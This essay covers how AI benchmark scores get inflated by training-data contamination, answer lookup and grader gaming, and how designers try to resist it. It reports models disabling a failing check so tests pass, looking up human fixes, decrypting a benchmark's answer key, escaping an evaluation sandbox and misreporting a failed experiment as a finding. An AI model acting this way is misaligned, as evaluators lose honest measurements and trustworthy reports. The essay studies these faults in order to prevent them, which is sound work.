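# Designing AI benchmarks that resist memorisation and gaming

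## How a benchmark score can rise without the ability it is meant to measure

An AI benchmark is a standardised test. Several AI systems attempt the same questions or tasks, a scoring rule marks their output, and the marks add up to a score that people can compare. Developers quote these scores when they release a system, and buyers and governments use them to decide what to adopt or what to worry about. Most of the systems are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text. Others are agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a task in many steps.

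A benchmark score is useful only to the extent that it tracks the ability people take it to measure. This is called construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines, roughly, as whether a test measures what its makers want it to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait like personality directly and have to rely on tests. The same is true of "reasoning" in a language model. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, surveyed 373 studies and concluded that scores can improve while the capabilities behind them remain uncertain.

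### The parts of a benchmark

An item is one question or task, together with whatever is needed to mark it. The ground truth is the answer or end state that the scorer treats as correct. The harness is the software that presents items to the model, gives it any tools and collects its output. The scorer, which may be a fixed rule, a person or another language model, compares that output with the ground truth.

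Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified as an example in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Each item is a problem in a popular Python library that someone reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent receives the report and the library's code from before the repair. The scorer then checks the agent's final code by running the library's tests, and the agent passes if the failing tests now succeed and nothing that worked before has broken. Models' scores rose from 40% to over 80% in a year. Some of that rise must come from better programming, but we can't tell how much from the score alone.

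### How a model comes to have seen the test

Language models learn largely from web crawls, which are automated copies of billions of web pages and can include published benchmarks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched 46 terabytes of such text for items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in the text. In one large filtered collection, DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the items they sampled from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, were dirty, as were 40.1% of those from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

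Newer benchmarks are uncontaminated at first but become contaminated over time. The older collections contained none of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, but a crawl from January 2025 contained three. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the contaminated items appeared with the correct answer as well as the question, in the same format as the benchmark.

Xu and colleagues traced several cases and found four ways that the text of benchmark items came to be online. Some designers had taken their items from the web. In other cases, other quizzes had copied the benchmark, papers and blogs had quoted an item as an example, or an item happened to match something already online. These counts describe text that a developer could train on, but they don't prove that any particular model was trained on it. They also miss reworded items, because the search finds only exact matches.

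Developers filter test items out of their training data, with limited success. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing the original questions still leaves paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion threads and text from other models, any of which can point to the answer. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues collected training texts that pose the same task as a benchmark item in different words, then ran several developers' published filters over them. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of these texts.

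### Five kinds of contamination

The cases above all involve the item itself reaching the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines contamination more broadly, as occurring when information correlated with the answer reaches the system by some route other than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It classifies cases by which remedy fails, whereas earlier classifications sorted them by how closely the training text matched the item or by how the match might be detected.

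The cases in this list differ in whether the model got the information in training or during the test. The training cases also differ in whether the information was about the item itself, the material the item was based on, the event that settled the answer, or the whole family of similar items.

| What reached the system | Remedy that closes the route | Remedy it survives |
|---|---|---|
| The item itself ("direct") | Keeping items private; removing them from training data | None of those below depends on it; privacy is enough |
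| The item's source material ("derivative") | Checking where items come from; items that no single source answers | Keeping items private |
| The outcome ("temporal") | Items about matters still unresolved at the training cutoff | Checking where items come from |
| The pattern ("distributional") | Altering items, or generating fresh ones from a published procedure | Writing items after the cutoff |
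| The answer, during the test ("acquired") | Isolating the test run and reading its transcripts | Every remedy on the training side, fresh items included |

ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, is a clear example of a benchmark whose test items leaked into training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of its test set, word for word, in data used late in the training of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. The developers had run a filter and were reporting ZebraLogic scores; they have since fixed the error. Keeping the puzzles private would have prevented the leak. Angulo and colleagues put paraphrased and translated items in the same category because keeping the original items private would prevent those leaks too.

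Their example of leaked source material is a private clinical genomics benchmark whose designer writes the items from published case reports. Keeping the benchmark secret does not help, because the reports were on the web before it existed, and a model can recall which gene a report tied to certain symptoms. They expect the same problem wherever experts must document an answer publicly before anyone can treat it as ground truth, as in medicine, law and cybersecurity.

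An outcome the model already knows is harder to spot. Suppose an item asks a model to predict, from older evidence, which gene causes a disease, but researchers identified the gene before the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. The model can then answer from memory, and checks on wording and sources will find nothing wrong if the item is newly written and all its sources predate the discovery.

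A model can also score well by relying on a familiar pattern, even when the answer is new. Angulo and colleagues report that models that do well on newly written mathematical word problems often fail when somebody renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Spiesberger and colleagues deliberately produced a related effect by training Olmo 3 on worked solutions to half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half. Training on texts that resembled the puzzles barely changed the score. When reworded puzzles made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, which the researchers estimate is the natural rate, accuracy on unseen puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points.

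Whether this gain counts as learning or contamination depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure the ability to solve puzzles of this kind, the gain is genuine, just as a student who works through past papers gets better at the exam. If it is meant to measure general reasoning, the gain should carry over to related tests, but accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed flat. That control is weak, however, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those puzzles to begin with. The effect also varies. On ZebraLogic, the same procedure added 11.5 points on studied puzzles but only 6.5 on the others.

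An agent can also find the answer during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a web-searching agent on six sets of medical questions. On one set, MedMCQA, the agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. When it opened a page containing both question and answer, it was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% when its search results had only pointed towards sites that host such material. Across the benchmarks, this inflated the score by an estimated 4% at most, presumably because the agent would have got many of those questions right anyway.

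Agents can also find answers outside the web. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents had found the solution to one of its hacking tasks in a configuration file that somebody had left accessible. In July 2026, models under test went further and broke out of the closed environment around a cybersecurity evaluation.

Clean training data and new test items do not prevent this kind of contamination, because the model encounters the answer after training has ended. A model's score on the same benchmark may be contaminated in a run with web access but not in a run without it. The benchmark's designers therefore cannot guarantee in advance that a score will be clean, so Angulo and colleagues want whoever publishes the score to disclose the conditions of the run.

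### What a private test set buys

Their central claim, which follows from the table, is that a held-out set (items the designer keeps private so they cannot enter training data) closes only the first of the five routes. This matters because holding items out is the most common remedy. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, has built a new evaluation programme around test data that models have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

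The claim seems right about what secrecy can guarantee but somewhat too strong about how much it helps in practice, since an agent cannot search for an answer key that nobody has put online. Angulo and colleagues partly concede this when they write that a held-out set loses its protection once it becomes reachable on the web. But secrecy protects only the answer key. CAISI found agents solving items in Cybench, a benchmark of past hacking-competition challenges, by looking up walkthroughs that competitors had posted afterwards. A private benchmark built from the same competitions would have the same weakness. Publishing some items and holding back the rest is also risky, because the MuSR experiment showed that training on the public half can raise the score on the private half.

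The categories are not always easy to apply. Angulo and colleagues distinguish a leaked item from leaked source material by asking whether holding the benchmark out would have prevented the exposure. A competition problem that a designer copies unchanged from the web is hard to classify this way, because the item is in the training data word for word, yet secrecy would not have kept it out. Angulo and colleagues have not yet tried the scheme on a broad set of documented cases, and in their own audit two outside coders often disagreed about when the acquired kind applies.

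### Gaming the scorer

A system can also gain points without learning anything about the answer. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for CAISI, call this grader gaming, where a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high mark without doing the intended task. Angulo and colleagues distinguish it from contamination by whether the system learned something about the answer or only influenced how the scorer treats whatever answer it submits.

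SWE-bench Verified offers an example of each. On two items, OpenAI's o3 looked up a more recent version of the library it was supposed to repair and read how a human programmer had fixed the bug. This is contamination because it gave the model information about the repair. On another item, a bug caused an internal check in the code to fail, and OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check. This gave the model no information about the proper repair, but the tests passed. As CAISI explains, the evaluator wanted the model to fix the issue, while the scorer could only check whether the tests passed. The result was a false pass, a wrong answer that the scorer accepts.

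The two faults need different fixes. Blocking web access would have stopped o3 but not o4-mini, whose trick only a better scorer would catch. Both faults were rare in CAISI's logs, which date from 2025 or earlier. At least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified runs succeeded by looking up newer code, and at least 0.2% by gaming the tests. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents attack software with known security holes, grader gaming accounted for at least 4.8% of runs.

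Neither label depends on the model's motive. NIST's accompanying page, *Background*, treats the evaluator's intent as what matters for measurement, whether or not the model understood the rules. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that do the task as intended.

### Four aims that conflict

A designer trying to prevent all this wants four things that are hard to have together: items the model has not seen, items that resemble real work, scoring that can be trusted, and results that other people can reproduce and compare.

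Real work tends to leave a public record, so a model may have seen the answers to benchmark items drawn from it during training. For example, a bug that a programmer fixed makes a realistic item with a dependable ground truth, but the fix is often on GitHub. Inventing a bug avoids this problem, but the benchmark's designers then have to show that it resembles the bugs programmers meet.

When a benchmark's items are private, outsiders have to take more on trust. Wang and colleagues call public benchmarks essential, despite the leakage they document, because everyone can test against the same items and examine the results. NIST suggests publishing data on a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest, which would partly address the problem. After MuSR, though, a designer would want to check how closely the two parts resemble each other.

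Automated scoring can also make a benchmark less realistic. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, Britain and Japan, warns in its guidance *Best Practice* (2026) that automating scoring favours abilities that a machine can easily mark over the ones the evaluator cares about. Fixed scoring rules are cheap to run and repeatable, but Anthropic notes that they can reject valid answers in an unexpected form. It describes a flight-booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but the benchmark marked it as a failure.

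Turning off internet access helps prevent agents from looking up answers, but it can also prevent them from installing software they need. CAISI left the internet on during SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install each task's software, as a working programmer would, and o3 used that connection to reach the finished repairs.

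## Taking items from real work or writing them for the test

A benchmark designer can collect items from records of real work, such as bug reports, finished code and professional files, or pay experts to write items for the test.

Test items taken from public records are realistic, because they record problems that one person had and another solved, and cheap, because a program can gather thousands of them. But models may have trained on them, and they can leave out information the solver needs because they weren't written as test questions. Experts who write new items can state exactly what they want and keep the items off the web until the test is ready. However, hiring experts is expensive, and the items they invent may not resemble real work.

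Two well-known sets of exam questions give an idea of the cost. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions released in 2025, offered contributors $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The prizes totalled $500,000, or $200 for every question in the final set, before the cost of reviewing them. For GPQA (2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, Rein and colleagues paid their experts about $95 an hour. Skilled people from other fields got only 34% of the questions right, even though they could search the web for as long as they liked. Other experts in the same field got 65%. Some of those experts had made careless mistakes, but the figure also shows that experts do not always agree with the answer key another expert has written.

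### How a bug report becomes an item

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the most closely studied benchmark made from public records, takes its items from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. A GitHub user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an "issue", a written report. A programmer with a solution then submits a "pull request", a set of changes to the code and often to the project's tests. If the project's maintainers approve the changes, they merge them. A benchmark designer can use the issue as the question, the merged code as a reference answer and the new tests as the scorer.

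Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran each project's tests before and after applying the programmer's fix, and dropped cases where the software failed to install or no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 items, about one in 40.

An issue averages 195 words, and a project's code averages 438,000 lines, among which the model has to find the few relevant to the issue. The model does not see the tests, and its change has to pass all of them. Some tests fail until the issue is fixed, and a median of 51 others check whether the change has broken anything else.

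In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of the issues. Jimenez and colleagues also compared results on issues from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models. They took this as a sign that models were unlikely to be cheating by reproducing newer versions of the code. The evidence was weak, because Claude 2 solved under 5% in either period even when given the files that needed editing, which left little room for a difference to show.

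Because the process needs so little human work, Jimenez and colleagues expected to keep adding issues newer than a model's training data. But the best-known version stayed fixed, as Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

### What cleaning up the records removes

Some of the original SWE-bench tests rejected correct repairs, and some issues were too vague to have one right answer. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the items, with three judging each one independently, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

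The result was clearer but covered a narrower range of work. The reviewers judged that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the items in under an hour, and that only three of the 500 would take more than four hours. These estimates may be somewhat low. When the research group METR had engineers attempt four of the items labelled as under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Still, most of the repairs are small. Brand and Denain cite an analysis by Amazon that classified 87% of the items as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as reorganisations of existing code.

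Brand and Denain blame the selection process. Requiring a merged change that comes with tests favours small, isolated bugs. Human reviewers then removed issues without a clear scope, although working programmers often get vague requests and have to find out what the person wants. The items also come from a few well-known projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies nearly half of them, and half of all the issues date from 2020 or earlier. A model that does well has shown that it can make small repairs to well-known public code, but a company's private code may be quite different.

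Some of the issues suggest a solution. Other researchers have called this a leak that makes the benchmark unrealistically easy. Brand and Denain disagree, because people who report bugs in open-source software often propose a fix, and many projects ask them to. Their view seems right if the benchmark is meant to represent that kind of work, but passing such an item is weaker evidence that the model can diagnose a fault by itself.

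### Tests that reject correct repairs

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models. The audit covered 138 items that the o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

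The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 items. In 35.5% of the items, the tests were too narrow, requiring details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for things the issue didn't specify. Another 5.1% had various other flaws.

An item from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who solved it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A model can make the diagrams work correctly and still fail because it gave its own function a different name.

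The tests for one item from SymPy, a mathematics library, check for fixes that the item's description doesn't mention. The original pull request fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The description covers only one of them, a case in which the function misses zero as a root, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem and then failed because they had not fixed the other two.

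OpenAI chose these 138 items because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 items, which is 16.4% of the 500 even if every item outside the audit is sound. That is well above the 5% to 10% Brand and Denain had estimated after checking 40 items that none of the five leading systems could solve. If a model that relied only on the issue and the code failed all 82, it could score at most 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

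When tests check for something the issue doesn't mention, a model that remembers the original repair can do better because it knows what they require. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. Flawed tests and contamination therefore make each other worse, because memory can help more than programming skill on such items.

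### Probing models for remembered repairs

OpenAI next looked for signs of memorisation in a chat version of its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It had another model, GPT-5, question each of them about every item in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the item's ID, description, original repair and tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it remembered. GPT-5 could change its questions, the background instructions and the opening words of the other model's reply, adapting to what had been revealed so far.

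After each turn, a model judge rated how much new information about the item had appeared, on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so a second judge checked the cases rated "strong" for leaks. OpenAI's staff then read the examples the company published.

All three models reproduced details of some items, though the published examples are not equally convincing:

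- GPT-5.2 received an item's number and part of its description, which said that Django should not query its database when a username is missing. It produced the exact condition that the programmer had added. That condition also covers a missing password, which the hint had not mentioned.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a repair to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word. However, these were lines that the repair deleted. They had been in Astropy's public code beforehand, so the model could have known them without ever seeing the repair, and an agent attempting the item would have them in front of it anyway.
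- Gemini 3 Flash received only an item's number and a request to recite it. It gave a close version of the description and the correct new rule for checking usernames, down to the line numbers.

The number is an arbitrary label specific to the benchmark, so Gemini's answer is hard to explain unless the model had trained on SWE-bench material and not just on Django. OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It did not report how many items each model remembered, so we can't tell from the probe how much of any model's score came from memory. Persistent questioning might also extract things that a model would never recall while working on the item normally.

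OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where its probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model that could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

### The replacement had similar faults

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks than its predecessor. Its designers drew on both public and private code but still used a program to extract items from projects' histories. The model has to add a feature so that new tests pass and old ones keep passing. On the 731 public items, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

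OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, of those 731 items. An automated filter flagged 286 items as suspect based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the suspect items in two ways. In one, AI agents inspected the code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed, and then a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken items (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each item and formed their own view before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken items (34.1%).

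Too-narrow tests turned up again, as did prompts that left out things the tests required. Some prompts pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests also checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass, which makes scores too high. The engineers chose this fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's items, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

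The two reviews were not fully independent, because both started from the same 286 items. Neither examined the other 445 closely, so they could have missed faults there. But their results agree well enough to support OpenAI's overall estimate that about 30% of the items are broken.

This makes the 80.3% look odd. A model with that score failed only about 144 of the 731 items, but even the more lenient review called 200 broken, so the model must have passed at least 56 of those. By the agents' count, tests that checked too little could account for about 30 of those passes. The model would have had to pass the rest despite a misleading prompt or an unstated requirement. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the reviewers may have been too severe. In any of these cases, the score does not reliably measure how often the model can build what somebody asks for.

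OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

### Why collaboration leaves poor test items

OpenAI's explanation is that issues and pull requests are written for people working together. A maintainer may ask what the reporter meant, the programmer may propose something different, and the two may settle on a solution after weeks of discussion. The original issue often doesn't record what they decided. The programmer may also fix related problems in the same pull request, as happened in SymPy. This causes no trouble at the time, because everyone involved can read the discussion or ask a question.

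Tests taken from real work were also written for a different purpose. A programmer writes them to confirm that a particular change works and to catch later changes that break it. Such a test can reasonably call a new function by name, because the function exists by then. A benchmark uses the same test to judge solutions by people or models who have never seen that function.

Careful filtering did not prevent this problem in SWE-bench Verified, where three engineers had approved every item that OpenAI's later audit found to be flawed. Reviewers may miss a narrow test partly because it looks reasonable beside the repair it was written for, and the fault shows up only when somebody solves the problem in another way. OpenAI says that AI models now make such faults easier to find because they can read many failed attempts in detail.

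This checking also reduces the labour saved by taking items from real work. The original SWE-bench items needed hardly any human labour, but engineers then did about 5,100 individual reviews to produce SWE-bench Verified, at least 800 more to audit it and about 1,400 to audit SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write coding benchmarks specifically to test models. These items would also need checking, but their writers could make the instructions and tests match from the start.

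### Professional work that was never public

Expert-written items can resemble real work rather than exam questions. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to turn their own past work into test items for *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations across nine large sectors of the US economy. The writers had an average of 14 years' experience and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz.

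Each item has a request, usually with some files to work from, and the finished product that the professional made. The files may be spreadsheets, photographs, engineering designs or recordings of customers. Half the tasks would take an expert four hours or more, and a few would take weeks. Every item had at least three rounds of human review, and five on average, and the writer revised it between rounds.

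Basing items on professionals' past work for clients or employers keeps much of the realism of a public record while avoiding most of the exposure. The discussion and repair of a Django bug are public, whereas this work has usually stayed in private files. The difference matters because, as Angulo and colleagues argued, keeping items secret does not help much when their source material is already on the web.

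The protection lasts only while the items stay private. Patwardhan and colleagues published the requests and files for 220 GDPval tasks. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data to AI developers, has since built a private extension of GDPval, and models do worse on it. Among five models on its leaderboard, Fable 5 falls from 78.6% on the public tasks to 65.3% on the private ones, while Gemini 3.7 Flash falls from 85.2% to 57.8%. Harder private tasks could explain the lower scores, but would not obviously explain why Fable 5 comes last of the five on the public tasks and first on the private ones. Training on the public tasks, or on similar material, is one possible explanation. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that private data is valuable.

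GDPval gives up some realism to make its items clear. Each request contains everything needed to do the task, and the model cannot ask questions. At work, finding out what somebody wants and where the information is can be a large part of the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find certain data, GPT-5 did worse. The benchmark also excludes tasks that depend on personal information, specialised in-house software or conversations with colleagues.

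Marking also takes a lot of expert time. No fixed rule can determine whether a legal memo or a sales presentation is good enough, so experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with the professional's without being told which is which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The main results used nine comparisons per model on each of the 220 public tasks, or 1,980 per model, which implies around 2,000 hours of expert time for each model. Experts still agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model judge, whose verdicts matched the experts' 66% of the time, but they do not consider it a full substitute.

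The best model in the original results, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Another benchmark of paid work, the Remote Labor Index, consists of 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder, in fields such as architecture, animation and audio production. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a similar marking method, in which people compare each result with a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched the professional on only 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Both benchmarks use real work and human judges, but they cover different kinds of work and produced very different results, so the 47.6% figure does not mean that AI could do about half of all office work.

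### Testing models on an employer's own tasks

An organisation can avoid some of GDPval's compromises by using its own staff's work. Staff know the unwritten requirements and can tell whether they would accept the result from a colleague. Epoch AI tried this in 2026, giving six models 11 tasks in the October round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

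In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) required models to gather context and use tools as Epoch's staff would. They marked the results against a rubric listing what they would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Hong and colleagues say that work of that standard from a person would have been rejected or sent back for revision.

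Human marking can catch mistakes like one GPT-6 Astra made while running a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A scorer that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report could easily have passed this work.

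Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, with more weight on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 of them, including SWE-bench Verified and a subset of GPQA.

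In the October results, the Claude model again did better on Epoch's tasks than the index would suggest. Fable 5.1 was behind GPT-6 Astra on the index, but the two scored the same on Epoch's tasks. So in both rounds the index was a poor guide to which of the leading models would do better on those tasks.

The index could be missing something that matters at work, such as the judgement to notice that an experiment has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that ordinary benchmarks might miss such things partly because designers favour tasks that are easy to mark and developers sometimes train models with the benchmarks in mind. But the 17-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks. There are so few tasks that a large difference on two or three could produce most of the gap, and the staff of one research group may want different things from other employers. Epoch also drops tasks once models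 can do them. It has already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and now partly automates that step in its own work. This keeps the test difficult, but an average of 65% in one round may not represent the same level of ability as 65% in the next.

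## Keeping items secret, new or not yet answered

Once a designer has good items, they need to keep the answers away from the models that will take the test. The designer can hide the items, keep replacing them with newer ones, or ask questions that nobody has answered yet.

### Hiding the items

The simplest form of secrecy is a held-out set, which the designer never publishes. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on a private set built to match GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. The designer still has to trust everyone who writes, reviews or runs the items not to pass them on.

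Encrypting a test's files prevents web crawlers from collecting the questions and answers in readable form. However, anyone who runs the test has to be able to decrypt the files, so designers often publish how to do it. The encryption then guards against accidental collection but doesn't stop anyone who wants the answers.

During a test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the whole answer key to BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are very hard to find online. According to Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), a Chinese article on why AI progress is getting harder to measure, the model ran hundreds of searches in 12 languages on one question without finding a reliable answer. It then considered whether the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the public scoring code and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its browsing tool couldn't read the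 original file, so it found and decrypted another copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that a designer puts in a benchmark's files. Because the sequence should appear nowhere else, developers can search their training data for it and delete any document that contains it. The string also makes it possible to check a trained model, since a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on something that contained it. Filtering works only if developers do it and people who copy the items also copy the string, which someone quoting a single question in a blog post probably won't do. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench, a large public benchmark with a canary string, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data.

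A maintainer can also keep the test files private and run every test itself. Developers then have to share their model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or let the maintainer send questions to the model through an interface. Companies rarely share their weights, because anyone who has them can copy the model. If the maintainer uses an interface, the company receives every question in readable form. It doesn't receive the answer key, but it could store the questions and have experts solve them.

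Al-Lawati and colleagues describe TRUCE, a system that can bring the model and the items together in a secure computing environment. They object that any private testing limits how often people can test and adds costs that fall hardest on open-source developers. Scores can also leak information about the hidden items. A developer who submits 20 versions of a model and keeps the highest-scoring one has fitted the model to those items to some extent, without seeing them.

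None of these measures hides the documents that an item came from, such as the published case reports in Angulo and colleagues' genomics example.

### Who could see FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. The following month OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on the benchmark. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch disclosed only after the demonstration that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known.

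Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the statements and solutions for all but a planned hold-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but couldn't share the problems with anyone else unless OpenAI agreed in writing.

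Epoch first replied publicly in a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, where it mentioned a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. It also said that a hold-out set allowed it to verify results independently. But the set was not finished. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the hold-out problems.

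There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and OpenAI's side also denied using them to guide the model's development. The second denial matters because a developer can benefit from test items without training on them, for example by trying several training methods and keeping whichever does best on the test. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured a score of about 10%. That score doesn't settle whether OpenAI benefited from having the problems, because the released model differed from the one in the demonstration and Epoch used a different selection of problems.

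OpenAI, whose model set the record, had access to problems that were kept secret from the public and its competitors. Outsiders had to trust OpenAI to keep a promise they couldn't check, and Epoch to tell them about the promise. A designer can reduce the trust required by finishing the hold-out set before anyone reports a score, and by publishing who paid for the items and who can see which parts.

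### Replacing old items with new ones

A model can't have memorised an item that didn't exist when its training ended. Some designers therefore collect new items continually, which lets them publish the items rather than keep them secret.

*LiveBench* (2024) takes its questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and datasets, and adds harder versions of tasks from older benchmarks. Every question has an objective answer, so scoring doesn't require a model judge. Each month the maintainers replace about a sixth of the questions, which renews the whole set in about six months, according to *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026).

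*LiveCodeBench* (2024) does something similar with problems from programming contests. Each problem has a publication date, so an evaluator can use only those that appeared after a model's training cutoff. An evaluator can also compare the model's accuracy on problems from before and after the cutoff. A sharp drop suggests that the model had seen the earlier ones. *LiveCodeBench* found signs of such contamination, and also that some models might be overfitted to HumanEval, an older set of short programming exercises, meaning that they did better there than their performance on new problems would suggest.

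SWE-bench's method of turning repaired bugs into items can also supply new tasks, as its designers had hoped. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the whole process. They started with about 450,000 pull requests from over 30,000 Python projects and used simple filters to reduce these to about 153,400. A language model then read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing the software, a step people had previously done by hand. It produced working instructions for at least one task in 31% of the projects. After running the tests before and after each repair, the researchers had 21,336 tasks, from which they chose 294 for the benchmark.

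They run every model themselves with the same simple agent software and the same prompts. On SWE-bench, each team had used its own harness, and a team might let its agent make several attempts and report the best as if it were the only one. They compared results on the new tasks with results on SWE-bench Verified and concluded that contamination might have inflated some models' scores on the older benchmark. A lower score on the new tasks isn't enough to show this, because those tasks may be harder. The evidence is stronger if one model's score falls much further than the scores of models that had matched it on SWE-bench Verified.

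New items can have the same faults that OpenAI's audits found in older ones. Badertdinov and colleagues had too many tasks for people to review, so they trained a model on the human reviews behind SWE-bench Verified and used it to label the new tasks. On 413 held-out judgements, the model was right about whether the tests were sound 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common label. On whether the issue was clear, it was right 79% of the time, no better than always giving the more common label (80%). A new benchmark built this way may still contain many items that a good programmer would fail, even if it is free of memorised answers.

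### Upkeep and comparison

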